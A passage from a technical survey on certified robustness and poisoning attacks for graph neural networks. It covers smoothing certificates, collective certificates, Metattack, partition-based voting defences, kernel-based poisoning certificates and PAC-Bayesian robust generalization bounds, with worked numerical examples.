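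On a sparse graph, though, flipping all entries at a single rate can add far more links than the graph had. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give the example of Cora-ML, whose adjacency matrix has about 7.9 million entries, nearly all of them zero. Flipping 1% of the entries adds about 79,000 random links, or 28 per node, when the average node has six. They instead delete existing links with probability $p_-$ and add missing ones with a much smaller probability $p_+$. The same applies to features, since most papers in Cora-ML contain few of the listed words. The average node was certified against about two deleted or two added features with a single rate of 0.1, and against 12.7 deletions or 4.9 additions with $p_-=0.8$ and $p_+=0.01$.

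It is easiest to see how a vote yields a proof when the noise only deletes links. Suppose the noise deletes each link with probability 0.4, and the predicted class gets a share $p=0.99$ of the votes on the clean graph.

- If the attacker deletes $r$ links, there is a probability of $0.4^r$ that the noise would have deleted the same links from the clean graph. In those cases, noisy copies of the two graphs have the same distribution. Only 1% of the clean votes go to other classes. Even if all of them fall within these cases, their share there is at most $0.01/0.4^r$, which is 39% for four deletions and 98% for five. The prediction therefore has a certificate against four deletions.
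- If the attacker adds $r$ links, the noisy copies match those of the clean graph only when the noise deletes every added link. The predicted class is then guaranteed only $0.99\times0.4^r$ of the votes. For a single added link this is 40%, so there is no certificate against even one addition.

Noise that also adds links can help with additions, but in practice Bojchevski and colleagues still found added links the hardest kind of change to certify. For noise that both adds and deletes links, they divide the possible noisy graphs into $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, where $r_a$ and $r_d$ are the numbers of additions and deletions. Within a group, the ratio of a graph's probability under the clean input to its probability under the altered one is constant. Assigning the known votes to these groups in order of that ratio gives the worst network consistent with the votes. The number of groups does not depend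 on graph size, whereas an earlier method could need on the order of $n^4$ groups for $n$ nodes.

Both kinds of proof remain valid for a single node, as they were for a single image, because neither assumes that nodes are independent. For a neural network with fixed weights, the prediction at one node is a function of one input, the whole graph, and the certificate covers changes at neighbours as well as at the node itself. The only independent samples in smoothing are the noisy copies of the graph, which the evaluator draws.

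A valid guarantee can still be of little use. Wang and colleagues' smoothed GCN had a certified accuracy (the share of predictions that are both correct and certified) of 49% on Cora against any 15 changed links. Chen and colleagues' network, which uses no links and so cannot be affected by such changes, was 61.8% accurate on Cora. The data splits differ, but a certificate against changes to links is useful only if the certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy of a model that ignores links.

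Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *AuditVotes* that with $p_+=0.1$, the accuracy of a smoothed classifier falls below 50% even without an attack. Their method repairs each noisy copy of the graph before the network classifies it, using the nodes' features to judge which links are plausible, and then discards low-confidence votes. They prove that the guarantee still holds with both steps. For test nodes that arrive after training, the method raised certified accuracy on CiteSeer from 14.7% to 72.6% against up to 20 added links.

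The 14.7% is roughly what guessing among six classes would achieve, so the noise had made the original classifier useless. The 65.6% that Chen and colleagues' network without links reached on CiteSeer is a better baseline. The gain over it is about seven points, with the same caution about splits. The guarantee also depends on the attacker not changing the features, because the repair step uses them. The 2020 method remains a common reference point, and *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) uses it on Cora to compare a new defence with a GCN.

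### One altered graph for all the nodes

Suppose an attacker can make four changes in the whole graph, and an evaluator wants to know how many predictions will stay the same. Checking each node separately and counting the certificates underestimates this number, because it assumes the attacker can make a new set of four changes to the clean graph for each node.

The collective certificate that Schuchardt and colleagues first published in 2021 corrects this. It starts from existing single-node certificates, which can be margin bounds or smoothing. For each node $n$, it also needs the receptive field $\mathcal R_n$ and $p_n$, the smallest number of changes at which the node's certificate no longer holds. Changes outside $\mathcal R_n$ do not affect the prediction at $n$, so only changes inside it count towards $p_n$.

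For changes to features, let $b_m$ be the number of changes the attacker makes at node $m$, let $\Delta$ be the global budget, and let $t_n=1$ mean that node $n$ loses its certificate. The attacker solves

$$\max_{b,t}\ \sum_n t_n\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{m\in\mathcal R_n} b_m\ \ge\ p_n t_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le\Delta,$$

where each $b_m$ is a non-negative whole number and each $t_n$ is 0 or 1. Subtracting the maximum from the number of nodes gives the number of predictions that are guaranteed to survive together.

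For example, ten nodes have receptive fields that do not overlap, and an attacker can make four changes across the whole graph. Each prediction is certified against one change but not against two, so $p_n=2$. Checking each node separately certifies none of the predictions, because all four changes could fall in that node's receptive field. The joint certificate accounts for the nodes sharing the budget. The attacker needs two changes in a node's receptive field to break its certificate, so at most $4/2=2$ nodes can lose theirs and at least eight predictions are safe.

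The same guarantee would hold for ten unrelated images if the attacker had one budget for all of them. The improvement comes from the shared budget, and links between the nodes can only reduce it. If the same ten nodes form five pairs with identical receptive fields, two changes can break both predictions in a pair, and joint counting guarantees six predictions. If all ten have the same receptive field, two changes can break them all and the guarantee is zero, the same as before. Locality, meaning that each prediction depends on a small part of the graph, keeps the attacker from using one change against many predictions.

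Solving the program with whole numbers is slow, so Schuchardt and colleagues let $b_m$ and $t_n$ take fractional values, which turns it into a linear program. Allowing fractions can only help the attacker, so the guarantee remains valid. For small budgets on Cora, where they could solve both versions, the certified share differed by at most 4.3 percentage points. There, the exact program took up to 94 hours and the linear one took seconds. The gap at budgets of several hundred changes is unknown.

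The linear program can also include limits that are not part of the single-node certificates. On Cora-ML, with a global budget of 1,000 deleted links, allowing only one deletion per node more than doubled the certified share.

For smoothed classifiers, the whole-number version is the best guarantee anyone can derive from the votes and receptive fields alone. It still overestimates what the attacker can do in some cases, because it counts changes regardless of what they are. Two nodes may share a neighbour, and changing each node's prediction may require deleting a different word there, but the program counts every deletion at that neighbour against both nodes. Avoiding this overestimate would require information about the network's weights.

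### What the increase from 7 to 351 measures

On CiteSeer, a graph of 2,110 papers, joint counting raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7.18 to 351.73. Schuchardt and colleagues obtained this result for a two-layer GCN smoothed with random feature changes, against an attacker who deletes words. They trained on 20 papers per class, averaged over five splits, and estimated the votes from a million noisy copies. Solving the linear program took 0.29 seconds.

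The figure does not mean that a typical paper could lose 351 words. The average is taken over global budgets $r$, each weighted by the share $\omega(r)$ of nodes that still have a guarantee at that budget:

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r\omega(r)}.$$

In the example with ten separate nodes, node-by-node counting certifies all ten at budgets of 0 and 1 and none after that, so $\bar r=0.5$. Joint counting certifies ten nodes at budgets of 0 and 1, nine at 2 and 3, and so on down to one at 18 and 19, which gives $\bar r=6.5$, even though each node's robustness is the same under both methods. The joint average would be even higher with more nodes.

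The increase to 351 is therefore mostly a correction to how deletions are counted. The network is the same, and 351 deletions across the whole graph is about one for every six papers. The joint figure is still useful because an attacker who wants to cause many errors has a single budget for all of them. For one particular paper, the relevant guarantee is its own certificate, which joint counting doesn't change.

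The improvement does not depend on smoothing. With the margin bounds of Zügner and Günnemann and at most 21 added words per paper, the average on CiteSeer rose from 17 to 971. Differences between graphs are harder to interpret. At the same global budget, node-by-node counting certified the largest share of nodes on Cora, but joint counting certified the largest share on PubMed. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the graphs. Size probably contributes too, since PubMed has about seven times as many nodes, so a given number of changes affects a smaller part of it.

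We learn more about the networks by comparing them on one graph. On Cora-ML with 21 deleted words, joint counting certified 76.9% of the predictions of a GCN and 74% of those of RGCN, one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested with adaptive attacks. It certified 88.3% for a network that replaces the average with a robust alternative closely related to the soft median. Like the adaptive attacks, the guarantees indicate that some defences offer no advantage over a GCN, but that discounting unusual neighbours does help.

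These percentages count stable predictions, whether or not they are correct, so a classifier that gave every node the same label would score 100%. Certificates also require a prediction to stay fixed even where the correct label has changed, so they can reward over-robustness. If the test nodes were present in training, a model that had memorized the clean graph would receive a perfect certificate, so Lai and colleagues tested *AuditVotes* on new nodes.

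### Attackers who can reach further by adding links

In a two-layer GCN, an attacker who may add links can bring any node within two links of any other. The receptive field in the program must include everything that could influence a node under some allowed change, so it becomes the whole graph. Joint counting then gives no stronger guarantee than node-by-node counting.

Evidence from attacks suggests that added links matter in practice, although Schuchardt and colleagues say they are less relevant. Nearly all the effective changes that Zhu and colleagues found on citation graphs added a link, and Bojchevski and colleagues write that adding links is easier than removing them in many applications.

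Bojchevski and colleagues also describe a way to use certificates against deletions when links have been added. Suppose an attacker has already added four links and the evaluator sees only the altered graph. The clean graph is then four deletions away, so a certificate against any four deletions, computed on the altered graph, proves that the prediction would be the same on the clean graph. Deletions cannot enlarge receptive fields, so joint counting works here too. The attacker may still prevent many nodes from getting certificates, but the evaluator then knows which predictions have no guarantee.

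*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who adds new nodes with arbitrary features, each with a limited number of links. The smoothing deletes nodes and links at random, so information from an added node reaches a target only if some path between them survives. Suppose that a direct link survives in 15% of the noisy copies, and that the predicted class has 80% of the votes and the runner-up 10%. To overturn this result, the attacker must influence at least 35% of the copies, half the gap between the two classes. Two direct links influence at most $1-0.85^2\approx28\%$ of them and three at most 39%, so the prediction withstands two direct links. A path of two links survives in only about 2% of the copies, so it has much less influence.

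The joint problem is to place the new links so that as many nodes as possible exceed their thresholds. It is NP-hard in general, and Lai and colleagues relax it to a linear program that takes about a minute to solve. When the attacker could increase CiteSeer's node count by 5%, node-by-node counting certified 0.0% of the predictions and joint counting certified 81.2%. Node-by-node counting certified none because checking nodes separately lets more than a hundred new nodes all link to the same target. The limit on links has the same effect as small receptive fields in other settings, because it restricts how many targets each new node can affect directly. The method does not cover new links between existing nodes, which Nettack and EvA add.

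### Networks in which everything has some influence

Many newer networks, including GPRGNN and graph transformers, have large receptive fields even without an attack, but in practice each prediction may still depend mostly on nearby nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues call this soft locality in their work on localised smoothing, in contrast to the strict locality of a two-layer GCN.

Their method gives each prediction, or each group of predictions, its own noise. Parts of the input that matter most to a prediction get little noise, which preserves accuracy. Distant parts get more, which makes the prediction less sensitive to changes there. The certificate for prediction $n$ then holds as long as

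$$\sum_m w^{(n)}_m\,b_m<\eta^{(n)},$$

where $b_m$ is the amount of change at place $m$, the weight $w^{(n)}_m$ is small where the noise is strong, and $\eta^{(n)}$ is the total that the prediction can withstand. These conditions replace the receptive fields in the linear program.

Suppose that each of the ten nodes in the earlier example also responds weakly to changes in the other nine receptive fields. A change in its own field has weight 1, a change elsewhere has weight 0.1, and the threshold is 2. To break a node with a total budget of four, the attacker has to place $b$ changes in its field such that

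$$b+0.1\,(4-b)\ge2,$$

which means at least 1.8 changes. Breaking three nodes would take more than five, so joint counting still guarantees eight predictions. A certificate that knew only that every node could be affected from anywhere would guarantee none.

Schuchardt and colleagues tested localised smoothing on CiteSeer with APPNP, a model that uses information from the entire graph. They divided the graph into five clusters and added stronger noise to clusters less closely connected to the node being classified. Compared with uniform noise, this gave a better combination of accuracy and certified robustness to feature changes, particularly deletions. In some cases accuracy was more than seven percentage points higher.

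The method was less successful at labelling the pixels of photographs. With a grid of 15 regions, it needed noisy copies from 15 distributions. It did better than uniform noise when both methods used the same number of copies per pixel, but mostly lost that advantage when uniform noise could use the same total number of copies. Labels seem to depend more reliably on what is nearby in a citation graph than in a photograph.

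### The cost of estimating the votes

The votes in smoothing are estimates, so every smoothing certificate holds only with a stated confidence. A joint guarantee for $N$ nodes requires all $N$ estimates to be right. To get an overall confidence of 99% in their original method, Schuchardt and colleagues allowed each estimate an error probability of only $0.01/N$, which for CiteSeer is about one in 200,000. This correction works even if the nodes' errors are correlated, as they are when all the votes come from the same noisy graphs, but it requires many noisy copies of the graph. For their earlier certificates, Bojchevski and colleagues needed almost 25 minutes to process the test nodes of Cora-ML with a million copies, or about half a second per node.

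*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a faster substitute for certificates. It tunes a test on clean calibration data so that, on average, at most a chosen share of inputs pass the test even though the attacker can change their predictions. This guarantee is weaker than a proof for each input. Unlike ordinary certificates, it also requires the clean test input to be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. This may be reasonable for nodes drawn at random from one graph, but nodes that join later may differ systematically from the earlier ones.

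Joint counting is now also used for data without links. An attacker who alters the training data must use the same altered dataset against every test input, even if the inputs are unrelated. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) both compute joint guarantees for this case, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* addresses altered training data on graphs.

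## Poisoning when the test items are part of the training data

Smoothing certificates and most other guarantees for graphs assume that the attacker acts after training, when the network's weights are fixed. This assumption fits transductive learning poorly, because anyone who alters a test node also alters the training data. Zügner and colleagues therefore retrained the network after each attack.

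An unlabelled node affects training through its neighbours. The training loss covers only labelled nodes, but a two-layer GCN predicts their labels from everything within two links. Suppose an unlabelled test paper is linked to a labelled one. Adding a word to the test paper changes the network's scores for the labelled paper, and therefore the weights it learns. Those weights apply to every node, so the change can affect predictions anywhere in the graph. If the weights were fixed, the network's small receptive field would limit the damage to nodes within two links of the test paper.

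If the altered node is more than two links from every labelled node, the weights stay the same and the attack is ordinary evasion. So whether an attack on a test node counts as poisoning can depend on where the node is in the graph. A network that ignores links never uses unlabelled nodes in training, so altering an unlabelled test node can't poison it.

Poisoning also rules out the trivial defence of memorising the clean graph, because the defender never sees one.

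### An attack that anticipates training

A poisoning attacker has to choose a graph without knowing which weights training on it will produce. Günnemann writes this as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\hat G\in\mathcal B(G)}\ L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

The outer level is the attack, and the inner level is ordinary training on the altered graph $\hat G$. For evasion, the inner level would use the clean graph $G$, so $\theta^*$ would not depend on the attack. In poisoning, the model is trained after the attacker has altered the graph, whereas in adversarial training the attacker responds to the current weights.

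A small change to the graph affects the attacker's loss in two ways:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{d\hat G}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \hat G}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta^*}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\hat G}.$$

The first term is the effect with fixed weights, which is all that an evasion attacker can use. The second is the effect through the weights. Nettack ignored it when choosing its changes. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, computed both terms, using a technique that researchers had developed for tuning the settings of a learning algorithm. Their attack, Metattack, treats the graph as one of those settings:

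1. It trains a stand-in network, the linearised GCN from Nettack, for 100 steps on the current graph.
2. It differentiates the attack loss back through all 100 steps, which gives a score for every pair of nodes.
3. It adds or removes the edge with the best score, as long as no node loses its last link and the distribution of degrees stays similar.
4. It starts training again on the new graph, and repeats until the budget runs out.

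The attacker doesn't know the test labels, so it needs a substitute for the test loss. It can raise the loss on the labelled nodes, in the hope that a network that fits its training labels badly will also predict badly elsewhere. Alternatively, it can first predict labels for the unlabelled nodes and then raise the loss measured against those labels. The second option is possible only because the test nodes are available during training.

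The table shows a GCN's accuracy, in percent, after an attacker changes 5% of the edges. For comparison, Zügner and Günnemann also randomly removed edges within a class or added edges between classes, using all the true labels.

| | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.4 | 71.5 | 93.6 |
| Random changes using the true labels | 82.0 | 71.1 | 88.8 |
| Metattack, loss on labelled nodes | 78.0 | 69.7 | 83.7 |
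| Metattack, loss on predicted labels | 75.5 | 65.4 | 77.5 |

The best version of the attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by 6 to 16 points. On CiteSeer, a drop of about six points made it less accurate than a logistic regression that used only the papers' words, so the links had been adding less than that. On all three graphs, the attack caused less than one extra error per changed edge. On CiteSeer, for example, 188 changed edges caused roughly 116 extra errors.

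On Cora-ML, 71% of the changes added an edge between nodes of different classes. The random attack made only harmful-looking changes of this sort but did far less damage, so the class difference can't be the whole explanation. Zügner and Günnemann compared the added edges with the original ones by distance, centrality and degree, and found no clear difference.

To locate the damage, they changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, trained weights on the clean and poisoned graphs, and tested each set of weights on both graphs. Weights trained on the clean graph were 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph were only 52% accurate even on the clean graph. Nearly all the damage came through the learned weights, the second term of the derivative, so restoring the original edges after training would hardly have helped.

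This is true of Metattack's changes but not of graphs in general, because evasion attacks such as PR-BCD do a lot of damage with the weights fixed. It is not clear that poisoning does more harm than evasion, although *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) gives this as its reason for studying poisoning. With 5% of the edges changed, Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML by 8 points, while PR-BCD lowered it by 15 in later experiments by Akhondzadeh and colleagues. The two results are not directly comparable, since PR-BCD had access to the trained network and attacked nodes that arrived after training. But retraining can either increase or reduce the damage, because it gives the attacker a way to corrupt the weights and also gives the network a chance to adapt to the altered graph.

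Attackers can also poison labels without changing the graph. The two-level problem is the same, with false labels in place of false edges. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* splits the attacker's choice into which nodes to mislabel and which labels to give them. It approximates the choice of nodes by looking for those whose labels fit badly with their neighbours' labels, so the links provide evidence about which labels are false.

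### One vote for each altered sample

For independent data, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a simple way to guarantee a prediction against poisoning without solving the two-level problem. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A poisoned sample can affect only the model whose part contains it.

Suppose 100 models vote 60 to 40 for one class. Each altered sample can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up. Nine altered samples leave the vote at 51 to 49 or better, so they cannot change the prediction. A tenth could produce a tie, and the outcome would then depend on the tie-breaking rule.

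Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, and against nine on CIFAR-10. The guarantee is much stronger when the attacker can only falsify labels. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, dividing CIFAR-10's labels among 1,000 models gives a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels.

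The proof doesn't use statistical independence. The 2026 paper restates it for any collection of items, linked or not. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class and $n_{c'}$ the number for another class, and suppose that one altered item can reach at most $d$ parts. Then $r$ altered items cannot change the prediction if, for every other class $c'$,

$$d\,r\ \le\ \Big\lfloor\frac{n_c-n_{c'}-[c'\text{ wins ties}]}{2}\Big\rfloor,$$

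where the bracket is 1 if a tie would go to $c'$ and 0 otherwise. The part that an item goes into must not depend on any other item that the attacker could alter, and training must be deterministic, so that a model with unchanged data comes out the same.

Links can change $d$. In the example, the right side is 9 if the runner-up wins ties. If each altered node reaches three parts, the guarantee covers only three altered nodes, because four could affect 12 votes.

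$d$ can easily become large on a graph. If each model is given some of the papers in a citation graph, along with their neighbours so that a GNN can combine their features, a paper with six links can appear in seven parts. The 60 to 40 vote then guarantees the result against only one such paper, and gives no guarantee against even a single paper with nine or more links.

Reusing data is not always harmful. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each independent sample to train several models, and gets stronger guarantees than when each sample is used for only one. But the defender there controls how many models each sample affects, whereas on a graph divided by neighbourhood, an attacker can make a node affect more models by adding links to it.

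### Dividing the messages instead of the nodes

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) restores a small bound by dividing the links among parts that each contain every node. The method, PGNNCert, has two versions.

The first version assigns each edge to one part using a fixed function of the two nodes' IDs, so adding or deleting an edge affects one model. A new node with ten links can affect ten models, because each link may go to a different part.

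The second version treats each edge as two directed edges, one for each direction in which information can flow. It puts all the directed edges leaving a node into the same part, so the node can influence its neighbours in only one of the models, however many neighbours it has. The drawback is that the two directions of an original edge can now fall into different parts.

| Change to the training graph | Models affected if edges are divided | Models affected if outgoing connections are divided |
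|---|---|---|
| One edge added or deleted | 1 | 2 |
| One unlabelled node with ten links added or deleted | up to 10 | 1 |

With the 60 to 40 vote, the first version guarantees the result against nine changed edges. The second guarantees it against only four changed edges, but also against nine new nodes with any number of links. Because neither version uses randomness, these guarantees hold with certainty, unlike those from smoothing.

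Li and colleagues also claim a guarantee against altered features. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* objects that the guarantee holds only when the task is to classify separate graphs, because in node classification every node is in every part. The objection seems right at least for labelled nodes, because a labelled node's own features enter every model's training loss, so altering them could affect every vote.

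### When the parts contain too little graph

On Cora-ML, Li and colleagues report 68% accuracy for their vote among GCNs, compared with 73% for a single GCN. With 60 models, the vote was still 66.1% accurate after Metattack had made 40 changes, which is more than the guarantee covers. This is encouraging, although Metattack was not designed to attack a vote.

The 2026 paper ran PGNNCert's published code on the original data splits and found the method less accurate than a simple baseline network that ignores links, on every dataset and at every attack size.

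In the 2026 experiments, a plain vote among GCNs fell below the baseline once there were more than about 30 parts. The reason may be that each part has too few links. Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. Dividing the links among 60 models gives each about 133, so at least nine in ten papers have no link in any given part. Each model is then close to a network without links, but still has to learn from a few scattered ones.

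Dividing the training set among many models can also leave each one with too few labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even 1,000 models get 50 labels each. On Cora-ML, with 30% of the papers labelled, 80 models get about ten labels each for seven classes. Their vote was only about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single GCN.

Labels are scarce because the benchmark is small, and an equally small image dataset would have the same problem. Links are scarce because dividing the graph cuts the useful links between papers in different parts, whereas dividing an image dataset leaves each image whole.

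ST-GPA, the remedy in the 2026 paper, has each model fill in the labels or links missing from its own part. For labels, it first uses label propagation, then trains a GNN and adopts its most confident predictions as pseudo-labels. For links, it trains a first GNN on the few available edges and adds artificial edges between nodes that this GNN predicts, with high confidence, to be in the same class. A second GNN then trains on the enlarged graph. No information passes between parts, so an altered label or edge still affects only one vote.

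This raised the accuracy of the vote on Cora-ML to around 80% when only labels were at risk and 76% when only links were. The second figure exceeds the 74% of the network without links, so the guarantee against changed links now has some value. But the experiments used 800 parts, each with about ten real links. Nearly all the links the models learn from are artificial, derived from the papers' words and labels. The guarantee may be strong largely because the models hardly depend on the real links. A comparison with a network that uses only artificial links would show how much the real ones contribute.

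The method also depends on homophily, since it links nodes that seem to belong to the same class. On synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class. Guarding against false labels and false links together was even harder, and on the smaller graphs the method gave hardly any guarantee against even one change.

### Certificates that include the training

Voting certificates treat each model as a black box, so they assume that any change in a part could reverse that model's vote. A different approach analyses what training would actually do with the altered data. It relies on a result about very wide neural networks: if their layers are wide enough, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes how they train. For nodes $i$ and $j$, it is

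$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb E_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f(G)_i\cdot\nabla_\theta f(G)_j\big],$$

where the average is over the random initial weights. Roughly, $Q_{ij}$ measures how far a training step on node $j$ moves the output at node $i$. The features and links of the whole graph enter through $Q$.

With a suitable loss, training such a network gives the same result as training a support vector machine with this kernel. For two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the output at a test node $t$ is

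$$p_t=\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

and its sign is the prediction. Training only has to find the numbers $\alpha_i$, which say how much each labelled node counts.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every $\alpha_i$ stays at 1. Three labelled nodes of class $+1$ have kernel values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 with the test node, and one node of class $-1$ has a value of 0.2. The output is $1.1-0.2=0.9$. Flipping the label of one node with value 0.4 lowers the output by 0.8, to 0.1, so no single flip changes the prediction. Flipping the labels of both such nodes lowers it to −0.7, which changes the prediction.

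In practice, the $\alpha_i$ change with the labels. But finding them is a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes the solution exactly. Replacing the inner training problem with these conditions leaves a single-level problem, much as Torkamani and Lowd had used duality to remove an inner maximum. This problem can then be rewritten as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

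*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to attackers who alter features. Such an attacker changes $Q$ itself, so the method uses upper and lower limits on each entry of $Q$. These limits allow some kernels that no real attack could produce, so the certificates are valid but conservative, particularly for large changes.

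*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) deals with false labels. These leave $Q$ unchanged, so no such approximation is needed. The program finds the worst possible set of false labels, so a node without a certificate really is vulnerable.

Both certificates apply strictly to infinitely wide networks. They hold for finite networks only with high probability and only if the layers are wide enough. The computation can also grow exponentially with the number of labelled nodes. The scarcity of labels that weakened the voting method makes this computation feasible, and most of the two-class experiments on real graphs used only ten labels per class.

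### Whether links help against poisoned data

To measure how much the transductive setting exposes a GNN to poisoning, Gosch and colleagues let the attacker alter only unlabelled nodes. A neural network that ignores links never trains on those nodes, so this attack cannot affect its training. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, nearly all the GNNs still had higher certified accuracy than this network for small and moderate changes, because they were more accurate to begin with and this outweighed their greater exposure.

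GNNs also did better when the attacker could alter every labelled node. The same was true of most GNNs under backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test node. On synthetic graphs, adding more links improved the guarantees against small changes but made them much worse against large ones. Some of that decline may be due to the certificates becoming less precise as the changes grow.

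The exact certificates for labels do not have this weakness, and they show a similar pattern. The next table gives the percentage of predictions on two-class Cora-ML that no choice of false labels could change when the attacker must use the same false labels against all test nodes. APPNP is the older network with fixed weights for neighbourhoods of different sizes.

| False labels out of 20 | GCN | APPNP | Network without links |
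|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 62.4 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 45.6 | 40.0 |

Links clearly help against one false label, but the advantage shrinks as the attack grows. Sabanayagam and colleagues found that having the networks give more weight to links improved robustness up to intermediate attack budgets and reduced it at larger ones. Denser and more homophilous synthetic graphs showed the same pattern. In 2013, Torkamani and Lowd saw a similar reversal with their ordinary Markov network.

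With four false labels, certifying each node separately gave no guarantees for any GNN on this graph. Joint certification, which assumes the same set of false labels for every node, guaranteed more than 40% of the predictions.

For several networks, the guaranteed share also nearly stopped falling between three and five false labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain this plateau, which also appeared to some extent in a network without links. One possibility is that a few false labels are enough to make the network put almost every node in the same class. Nodes already in that class would keep their predictions, and the attacker would need a different, larger set of false labels to change those too.

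## Error bounds when samples depend on each other

Researchers measure robust accuracy on some test nodes mainly to estimate how robust a model would be on others. For independent samples, statistical theory bounds the error of such estimates and shows how much data robust training needs. Most of the difficulties discussed so far came from shared inputs and shared budgets, but these error bounds and data requirements assume that the samples are statistically independent.

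### Robust learning from independent samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a robust classifier can need far more training data than an accurate one. In their example, each sample has $d$ features and belongs to one of two classes. The classes have opposite averages, and every feature has normal noise with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. One labelled sample is enough to learn a classifier that is right 99% of the time. But if an attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing until it has on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ samples.

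To see why, take 10,000 features whose averages are +1 or −1, with noise of standard deviation 5. A linear classifier that uses one labelled sample as its weights gives a new sample of the same class a score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the score is rarely negative. But most of each weight is noise, which an attacker can exploit. Shifting every feature by 0.5 in the worst direction lowers the score by about 20,000. If the classifier averages 25 labelled samples instead, much of the noise cancels, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,800.

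How much extra training data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo small shifts by rounding each feature before using it, and then needs hardly more data than an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR10, a set of photographs, the adversarially trained network of Schmidt and colleagues fitted its training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 percentage points lower than on the training images.

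Several theorems bound this gap for ordinary neural networks. Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, proved what may be the first such bound for GNNs.

### A robust bound for separate graphs

Sun and Lin consider a network that gives each graph one label. Let the robust margin on a graph be the score of the true class minus the highest other score, after the attacker has made this difference as small as possible. Let $R_0$ be the probability that a new graph has a robust margin of zero or less, and $\hat R_\gamma$ the share of training graphs whose robust margin is at most $\gamma$. For a GCN with $l$ layers, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

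$$R_0\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,l^2h\log(lh)\,\Phi+\log(ml/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,m}}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of training graphs, $h$ is the largest layer width, $B$ limits the size of the features, $\varepsilon$ limits the attacker's change to them, and $\Phi$ grows with the network's weights.

The proof adds random noise to the network's weights. If the robust margins hardly change, many similar networks would have done equally well, which limits how much this one can have overfitted its training data. The attacker's best graph changes with the weights, but the robust margin changes by no more than the largest change in the ordinary margin across the graphs the attacker can choose.

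The highest degree, $d_{\max}$, does not appear in the bound because a GCN scales neighbours' weights by the degrees. An earlier bound on ordinary error grew with $d_{\max}^{(l-1)/2}$, which is a factor of 100 for three layers and a highest degree of 100. For networks that sum neighbours' vectors without scaling, the bound can still include a factor of up to $d_{\max}^{\,l-2}$.

The number of nodes does not appear in the bound either, because the network averages over the nodes before predicting. It can still affect the bound through $B$, which limits the feature matrix as a whole. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* instead limits each node's features separately. It also replaces the leading width-dependent factor with the number of classes, which tightens the bound for wide networks.

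The bound does not depend on how many edges the attacker may change. However, it covers only the gap between training and test error, so it does not show that a GCN withstands such changes. An attacker who can rewire every training graph would probably make $\hat R_\gamma$ very high.

The bound is also loose. Suppose a network has three layers of width 64, and each weight matrix has a largest singular value of 1 and squared entries that sum to 10. Let $B=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$. Even if the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1, the bound would be uninformative with fewer than about 110,000 training graphs, because the added term would exceed 1 and a probability is never above 1.

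These results require the $m$ graphs to be independent, and Sun and Lin state that the results do not extend to node classification. The proof uses independence only in Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results can differ from its expected value. Adapting the proof would require a version of that inequality for dependent samples, as well as changes to other steps. Without the final average over nodes, the degree could reappear in the bound, since a GCN layer can give a node with 99 single-link neighbours a vector about seven times as long as any of theirs.

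### Counting dependent test nodes

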